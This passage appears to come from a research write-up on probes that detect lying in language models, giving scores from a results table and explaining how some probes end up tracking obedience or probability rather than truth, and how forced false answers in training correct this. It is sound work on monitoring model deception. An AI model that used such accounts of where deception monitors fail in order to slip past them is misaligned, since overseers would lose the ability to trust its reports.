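| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Factual statements, negations and forced false answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

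The first row is a version of Marks and Tegmark's probe adapted to conversations. Its training data included negated statements, which removed the correlation between truth and probability, and the probe scored perfectly on the test that separates the two. But true statements in the training data always complied with the request to state a fact, so truth was still correlated with obedience. On the test that separates truth from obedience, the probe ranked nearly every pair backwards.

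Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by instructing the model to answer falsely in a third of the training examples, so that a true answer there was disobedient. Truth and obedience then agreed in about two thirds of the examples instead of all of them, and the probe stopped following obedience. They designed the training set and the tests around the same confounds, so the perfect scores are unsurprising, and the score of 0.976 with the same character is stronger evidence. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the first three tests but scored only 0.171 on the fourth, so it must follow some other confound that nobody has yet identified.
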